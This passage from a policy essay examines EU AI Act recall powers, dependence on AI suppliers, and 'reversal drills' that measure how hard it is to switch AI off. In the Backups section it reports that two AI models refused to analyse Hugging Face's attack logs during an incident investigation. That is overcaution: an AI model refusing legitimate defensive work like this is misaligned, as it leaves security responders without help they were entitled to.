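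The Commission began with requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first ones to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. Some were about developers' safety, security and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. News reports up to 2 December 2026 show no case of the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

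The unused recall power may still work as a threat, and the Commission may have had no case that justified a recall. But nobody knows how long a recall would take or whether it would succeed. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives one reason for doubt, reporting that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Even on the earlier date, the first requests came 22 days after the powers took effect, whereas the September incident at OpenAI was over in about three hours. The Commission will have to rely on developers to stop their own systems in fast incidents, so its powers are better suited to harms that build up over months.

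A better test of withdrawal began on 2 December, when the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Researchers could list the apps available on that date and record what share people in the EU can still download after one month, three months and a year. They would also need to count apps that return under new names.

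### Backups and shared suppliers

A government is less likely to stop an AI system if hospitals, banks or its own departments cannot work without it. Fable 5's absence was a mild test of this, because the model was new and its users had probably not yet reorganised their work around it.

While investigating the July attack, Hugging Face asked Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model to analyse its records, but both refused because the records contained real attack commands. Having a second model from the same supplier therefore did not help. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

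Different suppliers can also fail together if they share a data centre. Suppose a bank has a main model and a backup, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the bank has no model 0.01% of the time. If half of each model's failures come from a data centre that both use, the bank has no model about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. A measure of supplier dependence should therefore count the companies that sell each service and also identify the chips, cloud provider and underlying model that the service relies on.

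Open-weight models make it easier to cope with losing a supplier but harder to stop AI. An organisation that has downloaded one can keep running it after the developer withdraws it or goes bankrupt. For the same reason, a society may be unable to reverse the release of a dangerous model, because no regulator can be sure of recalling every copy.

### A reversal drill

An organisation could measure its dependence on an AI system by switching the system off for a planned period and recording how long it takes to restore an acceptable level of output and how much output it loses. Lost output is easiest to compare across organisations when it is expressed in days of normal output.

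Suppose a hospital normally reads 1,000 scans a day with AI and runs a ten-day drill without it.

| Day of drill | Scans read each day | Scans lost each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 |
| 4 to 10 | 900 | 100 |

The hospital reaches 90% of its normal output on the fourth day and loses 1,900 scans in all, or 1.9 days of normal output. If it loses 3.5 days of output in the same drill two years later, the system has become harder to remove, even if the contract and the law have not changed.

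The hospital must also measure quality, because tired staff could maintain their output by making more mistakes. It could check for lost skills by having the same radiologists read test scans without AI every year. Suppose they find 85 of 100 tumours before the hospital adopts AI and 75 three years later, while similar radiologists elsewhere who never used AI go from 85 to 84. The difference suggests that relying on AI led them to miss about nine more tumours in every hundred. A hospital whose radiologists kept their skills could still do badly in the drill if it had cut their number, and it would then need to hire more radiologists rather than retrain the ones it has.

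To protect patients during a drill in which a hospital works without its AI, the AI could keep running in the background. Doctors could consult it in an emergency, as long as the hospital recorded each consultation as a case it could not handle alone. Managers should know the month of the drill but not the day, because if they knew the day, they could bring in extra staff and make the hospital look less dependent on the AI than it is.

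A drill in which one hospital turns off its AI will probably understate the disruption to a whole sector, because that hospital can send urgent scans to a neighbour that still has AI. If a regulator withdrew the system everywhere, every hospital would need help at once. A region could therefore run the drill in all its hospitals together, starting with a few hours. It should also run one version that removes a single system but allows substitutes, to measure dependence on a supplier, and another that removes all AI, to measure dependence on AI itself.

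Drills can also make it easier to use the authority to stop a system. Suppose a sector normally produces $100 million of output a day, and a ten-day shutdown of the system would lose 1.9 days' worth, or $190 million. A regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the system is doing $400 million of damage that the shutdown would prevent, so the expected benefit is $160 million. The regulator would leave the system running. If practice cut the loss to 1.2 days' worth of output, the shutdown would cost $120 million and would be worth ordering on the same evidence.
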